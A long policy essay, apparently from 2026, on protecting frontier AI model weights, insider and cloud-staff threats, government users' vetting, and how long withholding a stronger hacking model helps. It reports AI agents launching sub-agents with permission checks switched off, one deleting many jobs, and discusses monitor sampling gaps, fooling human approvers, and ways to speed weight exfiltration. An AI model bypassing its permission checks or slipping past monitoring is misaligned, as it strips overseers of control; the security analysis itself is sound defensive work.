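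Recent events suggest that the higher levels are hard to reach. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) reports that American officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to enter several government systems, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. If they are right, organizations with decades of counterintelligence experience have failed to stop the kind of attacker that AI companies exclude.

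### Approval by two people

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights. Suppose that 100 employees can request or approve access, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding to steal the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. The chance that at least two do is about 0.5%, and those two would still have to find each other.

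This assumes that an honest approver would notice a dishonest request. An approver who sees hundreds of legitimate requests may stop reading them closely. Anthropic has found this with its coding agents, whose commands often need an employee's approval before they run. In the February report, the company called these reviews weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It thought this was probably because reviewers almost never find anything malicious. Requests for the weights are presumably rarer and get more attention, but the same habit could develop.

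Anthropic also makes stolen passwords less useful. Employees log in with hardware security keys on company-managed devices, and those with privileged cloud access must log in again every hour. Its systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved networks. These measures work better against an outsider than against an employee using an approved laptop.

### Vetting and watching staff

A developer has to keep vetting employees after it hires them, because a background check can reveal a criminal record or a false identity but not that a foreign service will recruit or threaten the employee two years later.

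Anthropic's published plans from October 2024 include a program that encourages employees to report insider risks, and research tools that let people work on a model without direct access to its weights. The company also planned regular searches of its offices for surveillance devices. It said many of the measures in the plans were already in place, but did not specify which.

One planned control is to plant fake weights as a trap. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to open a decoy file, so this avoids much of the false-alarm problem that affects classifiers, and even a single attempt is worth investigating. But a careful insider who works with the real weights every day may know which files are fake.

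### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit between machines, but not while the model is using them to answer a request. During that time, an administrator with enough control over the machine could copy them from memory.

Confidential computing tries to close this gap with special processors:

1. The developer sends the weights to the data center in encrypted form and keeps the key elsewhere.
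2. When a machine starts up, its processor produces a signed record of the exact software it is running.
3. The system that guards the key checks the record and releases the key only if the software is an approved version.
4. The processor decrypts the weights inside a protected area of memory that the machine's administrators can't read.

The method is particularly useful for models in other companies' data centers, because the developer no longer has to trust every administrator there. The developer still has to trust the chip's design and the approved software, because a flaw in either could expose the weights. An attacker who can physically handle the machine has more ways to look for such a flaw.

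The ten notable controls in Anthropic's February report do not include confidential computing. Anthropic may use it for some models, but the public descriptions give no reason to assume it protects Mythos everywhere. According to rud.is, the August report also lists ten controls, but the caveats on six of them are redacted. Keeping weaknesses secret is sensible, but it means the public list overstates the protection by an unknown amount.

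### The cloud companies' own staff

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay on an AI safety forum, argues that a developer's weights are no safer than its cloud providers' security allows. Anthropic had committed to resist corporate espionage, but the essay concludes that it probably could not withstand an espionage team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All three develop AI themselves, and a team at any of them would already have Anthropic's weights in its own company's buildings.

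Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied briefly that the May 2025 policy change dealt with the concern. The essay interprets this to mean that Anthropic counts a cloud company's employees as insiders and its executives as sophisticated insiders, whom the policy excludes. If so, Anthropic keeps its commitment mainly by defining it to exclude the problem.

People who think the essay exaggerates point to data centers' defenses against insiders and to hardware that can keep weights encrypted until a machine uses them. Its defenders reply that the machine must decrypt the weights at some point, and that very few security specialists would expect to stop a determined insider at a major provider.

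The cloud companies also have strong reasons not to steal. Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic, and all three would risk lawsuits and the loss of their other customers' trust. Theft ordered by management therefore seems unlikely. A technician or engineer working secretly for a foreign government is a more realistic danger, and the company's good intentions protect less against that. Serving Fable from more data centers puts more people in such positions.

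### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The size of the weights gives defenders one advantage. A model with a trillion parameters (another word for weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in

8,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte a second, the same copy takes a million seconds, which is almost 12 days.

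The delay gives security staff time to notice the transfer. If they have a 20% chance of spotting it each day, the thief has about a 7% chance (0.8^12) of finishing in 12 days undetected. With the fast connection, the copy would probably finish before anyone looked at the first alarm.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, as part of a set of more than 100 security controls. It called the limits preliminary. In February 2026 it described the weights it was protecting as "multi-terabyte". The limits are more effective for weights of that size because larger files take longer to copy out. At 1 megabyte a second, copying 3 terabytes would take about 35 days.

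Thieves can shorten these times. Storing each weight in half a byte halves the size of the file, usually with some loss of quality. If the weights are in 12 data centers with separate limits, a thief with access to all of them could take a twelfth from each and finish in about a day. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from copying the weights to a portable drive, and a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

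Selling the model to the public also makes a tight limit harder to keep. An answer of 2,000 tokens is roughly 8,000 bytes of text, so a limit of 1 megabyte a second allows 125 answers a second, or about 11 million a day. That might be enough for a few hundred partners, but hardly for a service with hundreds of millions of users. If the public service sent out 100 megabytes a second, a thief who disguised the weights as 1% of that traffic would finish in the same 12 days, and the extra data would be much harder to spot. Developers can inspect outgoing traffic as well as measure it, but security then depends on how well the inspection works rather than on the size of the weights.

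The limits also work only if the network is configured correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet, and then real computer systems, because of a configuration mistake in an outside company's test environment. No weights leaked in those incidents, but a similar mistake around a cluster that holds weights could remove a limit without anyone noticing.

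### Failures on record

The clearest case of insider theft at an AI developer comes from Google. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former engineer there, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers. According to the indictment, Ding copied the material into a notes app on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year. The documents were far smaller than model weights, so a limit on data transfer would not have stopped the theft. The case still shows that an employee of a company with a large security team can steal for months before being caught.

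*The New York Times* reported in 2024 that an outside hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

Anthropic had two embarrassing leaks in spring 2026. On March 26, *Fortune* reported that leaked data revealed Anthropic was developing Mythos, a model it had not yet announced. Anthropic then confirmed that the model existed and was being tested (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026).

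Anthropic also accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, which only connects a programmer to a Claude model running elsewhere. The code therefore contained no weights, and anyone who copied it still needed an account to use Claude. However, competitors saw how Anthropic turns a model into a working agent.

The source-code leak is weak evidence about how well the weights are guarded. Anthropic regularly sends Claude Code to customers, so a mistake in one release can expose the wrong files, but it has no similar routine for sending weights to the public. Know-how is also harder to contain than weights, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains, because it is spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories. Someone can pass on a useful method in a short conversation, but not a terabyte of weights. Still, the leak shows that Anthropic's checks can miss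 an obvious error, and the company's April risk report on Mythos Preview disclosed less visible ones in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic judged the risk small for that model but said the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable ones.

From May 2025 to April 2026, an error kept Anthropic's biology classifiers from running on traffic from the contractors who rate Claude's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access. According to rud.is, the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. A later review of retained conversations found no evidence of worrying misuse. The contractors had only hosted access, but the episode matters for the security of the weights because it shows that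 an important control can be off for eleven months without anyone noticing.

### AI agents as insiders

Developers' AI agents now work on internal systems with some of the access employees have. rud.is describes a case from the August report in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic learned about these agents only because of the deletion. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but had no monitoring record to confirm this.

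Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass. Its later monitoring of Mythos 5.1 still found very rare cases where the model started agents with permission checks disabled, apparently to finish the user's task. Neither report describes an agent trying to copy weights. The greater danger to the weights is that an outsider could take over an agent with broad access, or that an employee could use one to steal them.

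Anthropic monitors the agents unevenly. It checks 25% of the important actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic in which models use tools. If it samples each action independently at 0.2%, an agent that takes 100 actions has an 82% chance of having none of them checked. A researcher from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

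### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

As of early December 2026, no theft of a frontier model's weights from a developer or its cloud host is publicly known. The *Financial Times* story describes vulnerability and does not report a theft. Chinese developers' own research and the distillation described earlier are enough to explain their progress without a theft.

Stealing the weights need not cause any visible damage, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Anthropic found its misbehaving agent because jobs had disappeared, but nothing would disappear if a thief copied the weights. A developer that did discover a theft might have commercial or national security reasons to keep it quiet, at least for a while.

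The lack of known thefts is better evidence that criminals haven't stolen the weights than that states haven't. A criminal group would probably try to sell the weights, demand a ransom or use the model in attacks, and any of these could expose the theft. An intelligence service could secretly run a stolen copy of Mythos on its own machines for years.

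## What standards apply to government users?

AI developers are less able to stop theft by intelligence agencies than by anyone else, and at least one of these agencies is an approved user of the stronger version. The US government has used Mythos since April 2026. As far as is publicly known, an agency does not have to meet any standard before it gets the model. An executive order of June 2 called for a framework for the government's early access to such models, and officials finished one in August but kept it private.

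### Testing, using and gatekeeping

Governments test models before release, use the stronger version on their own systems, and influence who else may have it. These roles carry different risks. Testers need the model briefly, often with its safeguards off. Government users may keep it for months and run it on real networks. Officials who influence access may never use the model themselves, but they can favor friends or deny access to defenders.

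In the United States, CAISI does most of the testing under voluntary agreements. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models before release, and many other leading developers joined them in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. AISI does similar work in Britain. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models with their cyber safeguards off, so its testers could use the withheld abilities during the tests.

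The public may now learn less from American tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* story that cites unnamed sources. They said officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the June order.

The government's newest role is gatekeeper. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request, it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that requests like this are voluntary in name only, because every developer had just seen export controls take Anthropic's models offline.

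The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends classified networks, is involved in all three roles. Under the June order, its director decides which models are dangerous enough to come under the framework, and the agency helps design the rules for early access. It has also used Mythos.

### Which agencies have used the stronger version

Most of what is known comes from unnamed officials. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on April 19 that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was then arguing in court that Anthropic was a supply chain risk.

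The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, did not have the model then. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). So the agency with an offensive mission got the model before the purely defensive one, although Anthropic had restricted Mythos to favor defenders.

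Other civilian agencies waited longer. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) describes chief information officers who could not get the model, or could not find out how they were supposed to use it. One source said the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, had imposed a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic. Another said the office had lobbied for wider access in some cases. Anthropic briefed the information officers itself in early May.

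CISA received full access to Mythos Preview around June 10, still without clear White House guidance, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By July, the agency was reportedly scanning government code. CPO Magazine summarizes unconfirmed, anonymously sourced reports that the team doing this had already found a "large number" of vulnerabilities. The same team carries out practice break-ins at other agencies.

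Officials had considered making CISA the only agency to scan federal networks with Mythos, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). That would mean vetting one team instead of dozens, but it would also put records of the whole civilian government's weaknesses on one agency's computers. Axios noted that the administration had spent the previous year reducing CISA's capacity.

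After the June 12 order, which was meant to protect national security, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, though the agency may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports a US official's explanation that the agency's red teams, which attack their own side's networks to find weaknesses, had been using Mythos under Project Glasswing. They had no separate authority to use it, so the order interrupted security tests on the government's own internal networks.

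The attackers in those tests had apparently succeeded. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all classified systems within hours. The official said Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorized exercise. If even a weaker version of Warner's account is true, that is a good reason to let agencies test their own systems before someone else attacks them.

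Less is public about OpenAI's Cyber models. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI has a contract to provide AI services on the Pentagon's classified systems, but that doesn't show whether the military also has GPT-6 Cyber.

### What Anthropic can see

Whether Anthropic can monitor an agency depends largely on where the model runs. If the agency uses the ordinary hosted service, Anthropic's systems process every request, and the 30-day retention rule should apply unless the agency has negotiated an exemption. No published contract settles whether the rule applies.

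A classified network is separate from the public internet, so a model on it can't simply send its traffic back to Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which summarizes a *New York Times* report, says intelligence agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos also runs on older chips, which supposedly made it the only quick option for the NSA's classified networks.

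This implies that the NSA needs a working copy of Mythos on machines inside its own security perimeter. If so, the agency is an exception to the usual arrangement, in which approved partners never hold the weights. Anthropic would need the agency's cooperation to close an account, search a month of traffic or install a better classifier. The NSA's security is probably better than Anthropic's against most thieves, but an additional copy would still give them another target.

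The reported contract bars the model from processing Americans' data. It omits permission for "any lawful use", the phrase that had caused earlier talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon to fail. The White House wanted to use the contract as a template for other companies. The ban on processing Americans' data does limit what the model can be used for, but an outside company would have trouble checking whether an intelligence agency was obeying it.

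Anthropic may have had some people in a position to notice misuse. According to a *Financial Times* story summarized by Small Wars Journal (2026), about six of the company's engineers were working at the NSA to help it use Mythos. The newspaper could not confirm whether the agency was using the model in offensive operations. Engineers helping a customer use a product are poor auditors, since they depend on the agency for their access and could hardly report classified misuse to their employer.

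### The June 2 order and the private framework

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has two provisions on government access. One directs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". That provision includes no test for what is appropriate.

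The other order sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. Access will be subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The list is sensible, but the order gives no details of any of these requirements. They also apply only to early access, not to what an agency does with the model in the following year.

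The order does not mention contractors, offensive operations or allied governments. Three days after signing it, President Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of advanced AI by the military and intelligence agencies, so the administration was expanding that use before the access rules existed.

The order also creates a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. Anthropic has promised to take part. The clearinghouse should keep organizations from duplicating each other's work. But until patches go out, it will hold a list of unpatched flaws. Similar lists make Glasswing partners attractive targets, and this one will draw on many more sources. The NSA, which helps run the clearinghouse, also has uses for unpatched flaws.

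Some details of the finished framework have leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), only a limited number of government employees may use a model during the 30-day review. Agencies must store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. These are good controls on people and networks, but the account doesn't explain who reads the logs or what happens after the 30 days.

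The White House would not let industry representatives photograph the final framework at an August meeting, so they have been working largely from memory. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) adds that developers still did not know who in government would review or have access to their models. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said on October 13 that the framework was still unpublished. Without seeing the rules, agency staff can't easily follow them, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone does.

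### Older rules that partly apply

Federal agencies normally buy cloud services that have passed a security review under a program called FedRAMP. Reviewers check the provider's encryption, logins, staff screening and other safeguards, more strictly if losing the agency's data would do more harm. FedRAMP is meant to protect government data held by companies. It doesn't address how to keep a company's model secure when the government uses it, which is the problem in a two-tier release. Classified systems come under separate rules.

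Before granting a security clearance, the government investigates the applicant's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and much else, and it keeps checking afterward. Contractors can hold clearances too. Clearances surely keep out many bad risks, but some cleared people have stolen hacking tools. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, gave a large collection of the agency's tools to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in 2017. A clearance also doesn't limit what an honest official may do with a model on a superior's orders.

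One existing process, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, concerns the purposes for which the US government uses software flaws. When an agency finds a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, officials from several agencies decide whether to disclose it or keep it for intelligence and military use. The process's published charter favors disclosure but allows exceptions, and the individual decisions are secret. The process was designed for flaws that skilled people found one at a time, so a model that finds thousands could overwhelm the officials.

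| Rule | Check on the person | Check on the network | Check on the purpose | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | Insider-risk requirement, without details | Cybersecurity requirement, without details | "Use" requirement, without details | Contractors, offensive use, allies |
| Framework, as reported | Few users, with logs | High-security storage | Review before release | Use after the review |
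| FedRAMP | The provider's staff only | The provider's cloud | None | The agency's users and what they do |
| Clearance | Background investigation, repeated checks | None | None beyond a need to know | Misuse that a superior has approved |
| Testing agreements | No public terms | No public terms | Evaluation of models | Whether testers may pass results to agencies that attack |
| Reported NSA contract | None reported | None reported | No processing of Americans' data | Operations against foreign targets |

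Together, these rules would still let a cleared contractor on a secure network use Mythos to write an exploit for an undisclosed flaw and share it with another agency. That may be lawful and even wise, but the developer would have no say in it and might never find out.

### Nationality as a test

The June 12 order used a different test, requiring Anthropic to keep both models from every foreign national, in the United States or abroad. Albergotti (2026) pointed out in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that the order covered many of Anthropic's own employees, and that a general rule of this kind might make frontier models illegal to develop, because every major American developer relies on foreign staff.

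The definition is broader than "foreign adversary" but narrower than "foreigner". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order covered people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, along with organizations incorporated elsewhere. It would therefore cover a British government tester but not a Chinese citizen with permanent US residence. Yet one of the regulations the Commerce Department cited concerns military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia and China.

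The legal theory was that letting a foreign national use the model counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as sending it to that person's home country. But the rules require a "release" of the technology, and someone who prompts Fable sees only the answer, not the weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service that falls outside these rules.

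The government's best reply is that foreign users could distill the model. The *Review*'s essay argues that this reply is weak, because programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreign national in the country as an export. Access to the weights, according to the essay, probably is a release. On that reading, the nationality rule has a firmer legal basis for the few engineers who can copy the model than for the millions who can only ask it questions, which also matches the security risks fairly well.

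There is a case for considering nationality. Foreign intelligence services can put pressure on their citizens through relatives at home, and Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Suppose that a developer has 10,000 approved users, of whom 2,000 are foreign nationals, and that one in 2,000 foreign nationals would leak access in a given year compared with one in 8,000 Americans. The developer should expect two leaks a year, one from each group. Banning foreigners would halve the leaks and exclude 1,999 people who would have done nothing wrong. Better logins and monitoring that halved everybody's risk would achieve the same and exclude no one. (The numbers are invented, and generous to the ban.)

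The nationality test is also much easier to apply to Mythos 5.2, the stronger version, than to Fable. Anthropic had no way to check Fable's users in real time, but it already asks individuals who apply for Mythos 5.2 for government ID, and it could ask for a passport. Applying the test to organizations would require every partner to sort its employees, including contractors, by nationality.

The government did not insist on that for long. On June 26 it approved a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again, while partners abroad had to wait longer. It was now approving organizations instead of individual people. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how the government chose the organizations or whether their foreign employees could use the model.

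### How allies got access

Britain has had the most visible access of any ally. Axios reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts had access to Mythos Preview through AISI. This made AISI, a testing institute, also an intelligence service's route to the model. The arrangement may be efficient between close allies, but it blurs the difference between evaluating a dangerous ability and using it.

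The June shutdown cut off this access along with everyone else's. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and hospitals were piloting. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports similar alarm in France, where presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau said that a nation that depends on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight".

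The American order cut off Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand from their best defensive tool. Ten days later, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance those four countries form with the United States, warned that frontier AI could sharply change cyber threats within months.

British access resumed, and by autumn AISI was comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5. The rules for other allied governments are unclear. In August it was uncertain whether any foreign government could count as a "trusted partner" under the American framework, and Conner listed the question as still open in October. Mythos 5.1 was first released only to US organizations, which suggests that being an ally doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

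Uncertainty about access can also weaken security. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Axios, in *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, that the risk of an American cut-off is "a big advantage to open models", because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. If an allied agency gives up waiting for Mythos and runs a Chinese open-weight model instead, it can't leak Mythos. But the American developer loses a partner that might have reported flaws, and no American safeguards or records would cover the agency's use of the Chinese model.

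### Are governments the safest users?

People who favor government access can argue that agencies are legitimate users because they act under laws, answer to courts and elected officials, and have a duty to defend hospitals, power grids and their own records. Agencies also have secure buildings, cleared staff and counterintelligence services, which few of the 200 or so Glasswing partners could match. Keeping Mythos from them while private companies used it would leave some of the country's most attractive targets with worse tools than a bank has. The civilian information officers who complained in June were worried about this.

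Governments have lost dangerous tools before. A group called the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools in 2016 and 2017. Within weeks of the most damaging release, someone built one of the tools into WannaCry, a worm that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a patch two months before the attack, but many users had not installed it. Officials also suspect that Chinese hackers entered sensitive CIA and FBI networks this year.

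WannaCry shows what a leak from a government user might look like. The NSA kept a software flaw secret for years for its own use and then lost control of the exploit, which others used in an attack that harmed people with no connection to the agency. An agency using Mythos offensively would produce many more exploits to store and protect, and it would have a reason to keep the underlying flaws unpatched.

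A developer also can't treat a government as an ordinary customer. Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon tried to cut its own suppliers off from Anthropic after the company refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. The same government later took two of the company's products offline in one evening. A developer that removes a government agency for breaking the rules, as it might remove any other partner, therefore risks losing its business.

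However, a developer with a model that nobody else can supply has some bargaining power, at least until a rival catches up. The NSA reportedly accepted a contract without the phrase Anthropic had objected to, because it wanted the model. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement, studies how contracts like this increasingly set the rules for military AI in place of laws (George Washington University, *Media Tip Sheet*, 2026). The drawback is that the rules then depend on how badly each side needs the deal that year.

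Gatekeeping raises a separate concern about legitimacy. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names one political party's national committee a trusted partner but not the other's. It gives no evidence that this has happened, and it accepts that a president may sometimes need the power to restrict a model. It objects to using that power without published rules or court review.

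The evidence so far supports giving governments access for defense, and CISA's scanning is one of the clearest examples. The case for offensive access is much weaker in a two-tier release, because the developer withholds these abilities from the public to keep exploits scarce. If a government still decides that it needs offensive access, it should make that decision openly enough that the developer knows what it is supplying.

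### What a vetting standard would have to specify

A usable standard would approve a named team for a named job. The NSA, for example, employs red teams, analysts and people who break into foreign networks, and they need different permissions. Contractors should count as users and meet the same conditions as employees, because the one well-documented leak of Mythos came through a contractor. Nationality could be one factor in vetting the few people who can access the weights, along with clearances and financial checks.

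A standard for government users would also have to settle where the model runs. If the developer hosts it, the developer can cut off access and has records of use. A copy on a government network needs protection at RAND's security level 4 or 5, since the most likely thief is another state, and someone has to confirm that this protection is in place before the weights arrive. An agency that can do its work through the hosted service should have to explain why it wants a copy.

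The standard should treat defending the agency's own systems, testing systems with the owner's consent, and attacking foreign systems as separate purposes. If it permits attacks, it should name the official who must approve them. It should also set a deadline, perhaps 90 days, for reporting flaws to the software's maker. Any extension should be signed by someone outside the agency that wants to keep the flaw secret. Sharing the model's exploits with another agency, a contractor or an ally should require the same approval as the original work.

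Monitoring is the hardest part, because the developer's usual reviewers can't read classified traffic. A cleared reviewer outside the user's chain of command could read the logs instead. This could be an inspector general, an independent watchdog that most large US agencies already have. The reviewer could tell the developer how many sessions broke the terms without revealing any targets. The agency should also have to report a suspected leak within a day or so, so that the developer can cut off any intruder.

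The June shutdown adds a requirement that nobody seems to have planned for. Agencies that use the model for defense need their own authority to use it, so that restrictions on the public version or on foreign customers don't accidentally stop their work. Allied agencies need the same assurance, with stated grounds for suspension and a way to appeal.

Nearly all of this could be public. A government can legitimately keep the names of the teams, the networks and the targets secret, but it has no such reason to hide the questions an applicant must answer. Anthropic publishes what a two-person testing firm has to prove before it may write exploits with Mythos, and a government could publish at least as much about the requirements for its own users.

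## How long does holding the stronger version back help?

Even perfect security would keep the withheld abilities scarce only until another developer released a model that matched them and lacked effective safeguards. For Mythos Preview, that took about six and a half months. The value of the restriction depends on how many flaws defenders fixed in that time. According to the public part of the record, they found flaws much faster than they fixed them.

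### The argument from preparation time

An attacker can use a software flaw only on machines whose owners haven't installed a fix. If defenders get a strong hacking model some months before attackers do, they can find and repair many of the flaws that attackers would later have found with a similar model. Even a temporary restriction is therefore worthwhile if the repairs come soon enough and cover enough of the dangerous flaws.

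Anthropic warned in May that if a rival's comparable model came out without strong safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software far more cheaply.

Holding the stronger version back helps from the time the first partners get the model until a comparable model becomes available without safeguards. A stolen copy or a lasting universal jailbreak would end that period early. Good security can prevent that, but it can't stop another developer from building a comparable model through its own research and making it available without safeguards.

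For a single flaw, the sum is

time to spare = window − (time to find and confirm + time to patch + time to install)

Suppose the window is six months, and a flaw takes two months to find and confirm, one to patch and two to install. Defenders finish with a month to spare. If a backlog in confirming flaws adds two months, attackers get their model a month before the fix is in place.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect on the window |
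|---|---|---|
| April 7 | First partners get Mythos Preview | Opens |
| April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matches it in AISI's tests | Stays open, because GPT-5.5 has safeguards |
| June 2 | Anthropic admits about 150 more organizations | Opens for them, eight weeks late |
| June 12 to 26 | US order suspends Mythos 5 | Partners lose at least two weeks |
| July 16 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | Stays open, because K3 is well behind |
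| October 23 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro, which does about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's newer ranges | Closes |

The first partners therefore had 199 days, and those admitted in June had 143. The closing date is approximate because AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, not the older Mythos Preview, which an open model may have matched a little earlier.

### How far open-weight models trail

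AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones at hacking. AISI tested an open model, looked for the closed model that had done about as well on the same tests, and counted the months between their releases.

It used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, at four levels of difficulty, in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws, with five attempts at each task. The other was its cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which it later tested Kimi K3.

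| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on the short tasks | Closest closed model on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | None: it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI put the lag of open models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The new figure describes GLM-5.2, since V4-Pro was further behind on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 is the right model to use because an attacker can download whichever open model is best.

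The true lag may be shorter. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, as a determined attacker would. It also treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer ranges and can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Only 8 of the 70 short tasks are at expert level, so the comparison has the least data on the most dangerous level of skill.

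In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the longer lag on the ranges as part of a general pattern in which open models can look strong on the surface but sometimes generalize less well than closed ones. K3.1 Pro's autumn results also came from ranges, so this weakness apparently didn't last long.

AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. One open model has since done so, with a lag of six and a half months, near the top of AISI's estimate. A single case can't show that the pattern will hold, but it is a reason to plan for a lag of months rather than years.

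Attackers may also pay less once an open model catches up. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro refused a few of the short tasks, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusals.

### Closed models that caught up without a leak

GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks. It scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level security puzzles, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to gentic.news. It completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, while AISI had found that Mythos Preview did so in three of ten. Ten attempts per model are too few to tell whether that difference is meaningful.

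OpenAI is very unlikely to have copied Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not released a public version whose answers a rival could collect, and OpenAI must have been training GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two companies evidently reached the same level independently at about the same time, so stricter vetting of Anthropic's partners would have made no difference.

Anthropic soon moved ahead again. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer build of Mythos Preview doubled its success rate on The Last Ones to six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten in the same round. The newer build also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

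OpenAI had put safeguards on GPT-5.5, so its release didn't close the window. But the window now depended on the safeguards, vetting and security of two companies, and a serious failure at either could have ended it. Safeguards also vary in strength. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the successor to GPT-5.5, refused 59% of forbidden cyber requests, while GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%.

Astra also brought another large jump in ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category.

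On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described its hardest cyber range, which both models solved with their cyber safeguards off. AISI spent five months building the network with a security company, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 of its runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which had come out about two months earlier. A setup error gave the models extra starting access.

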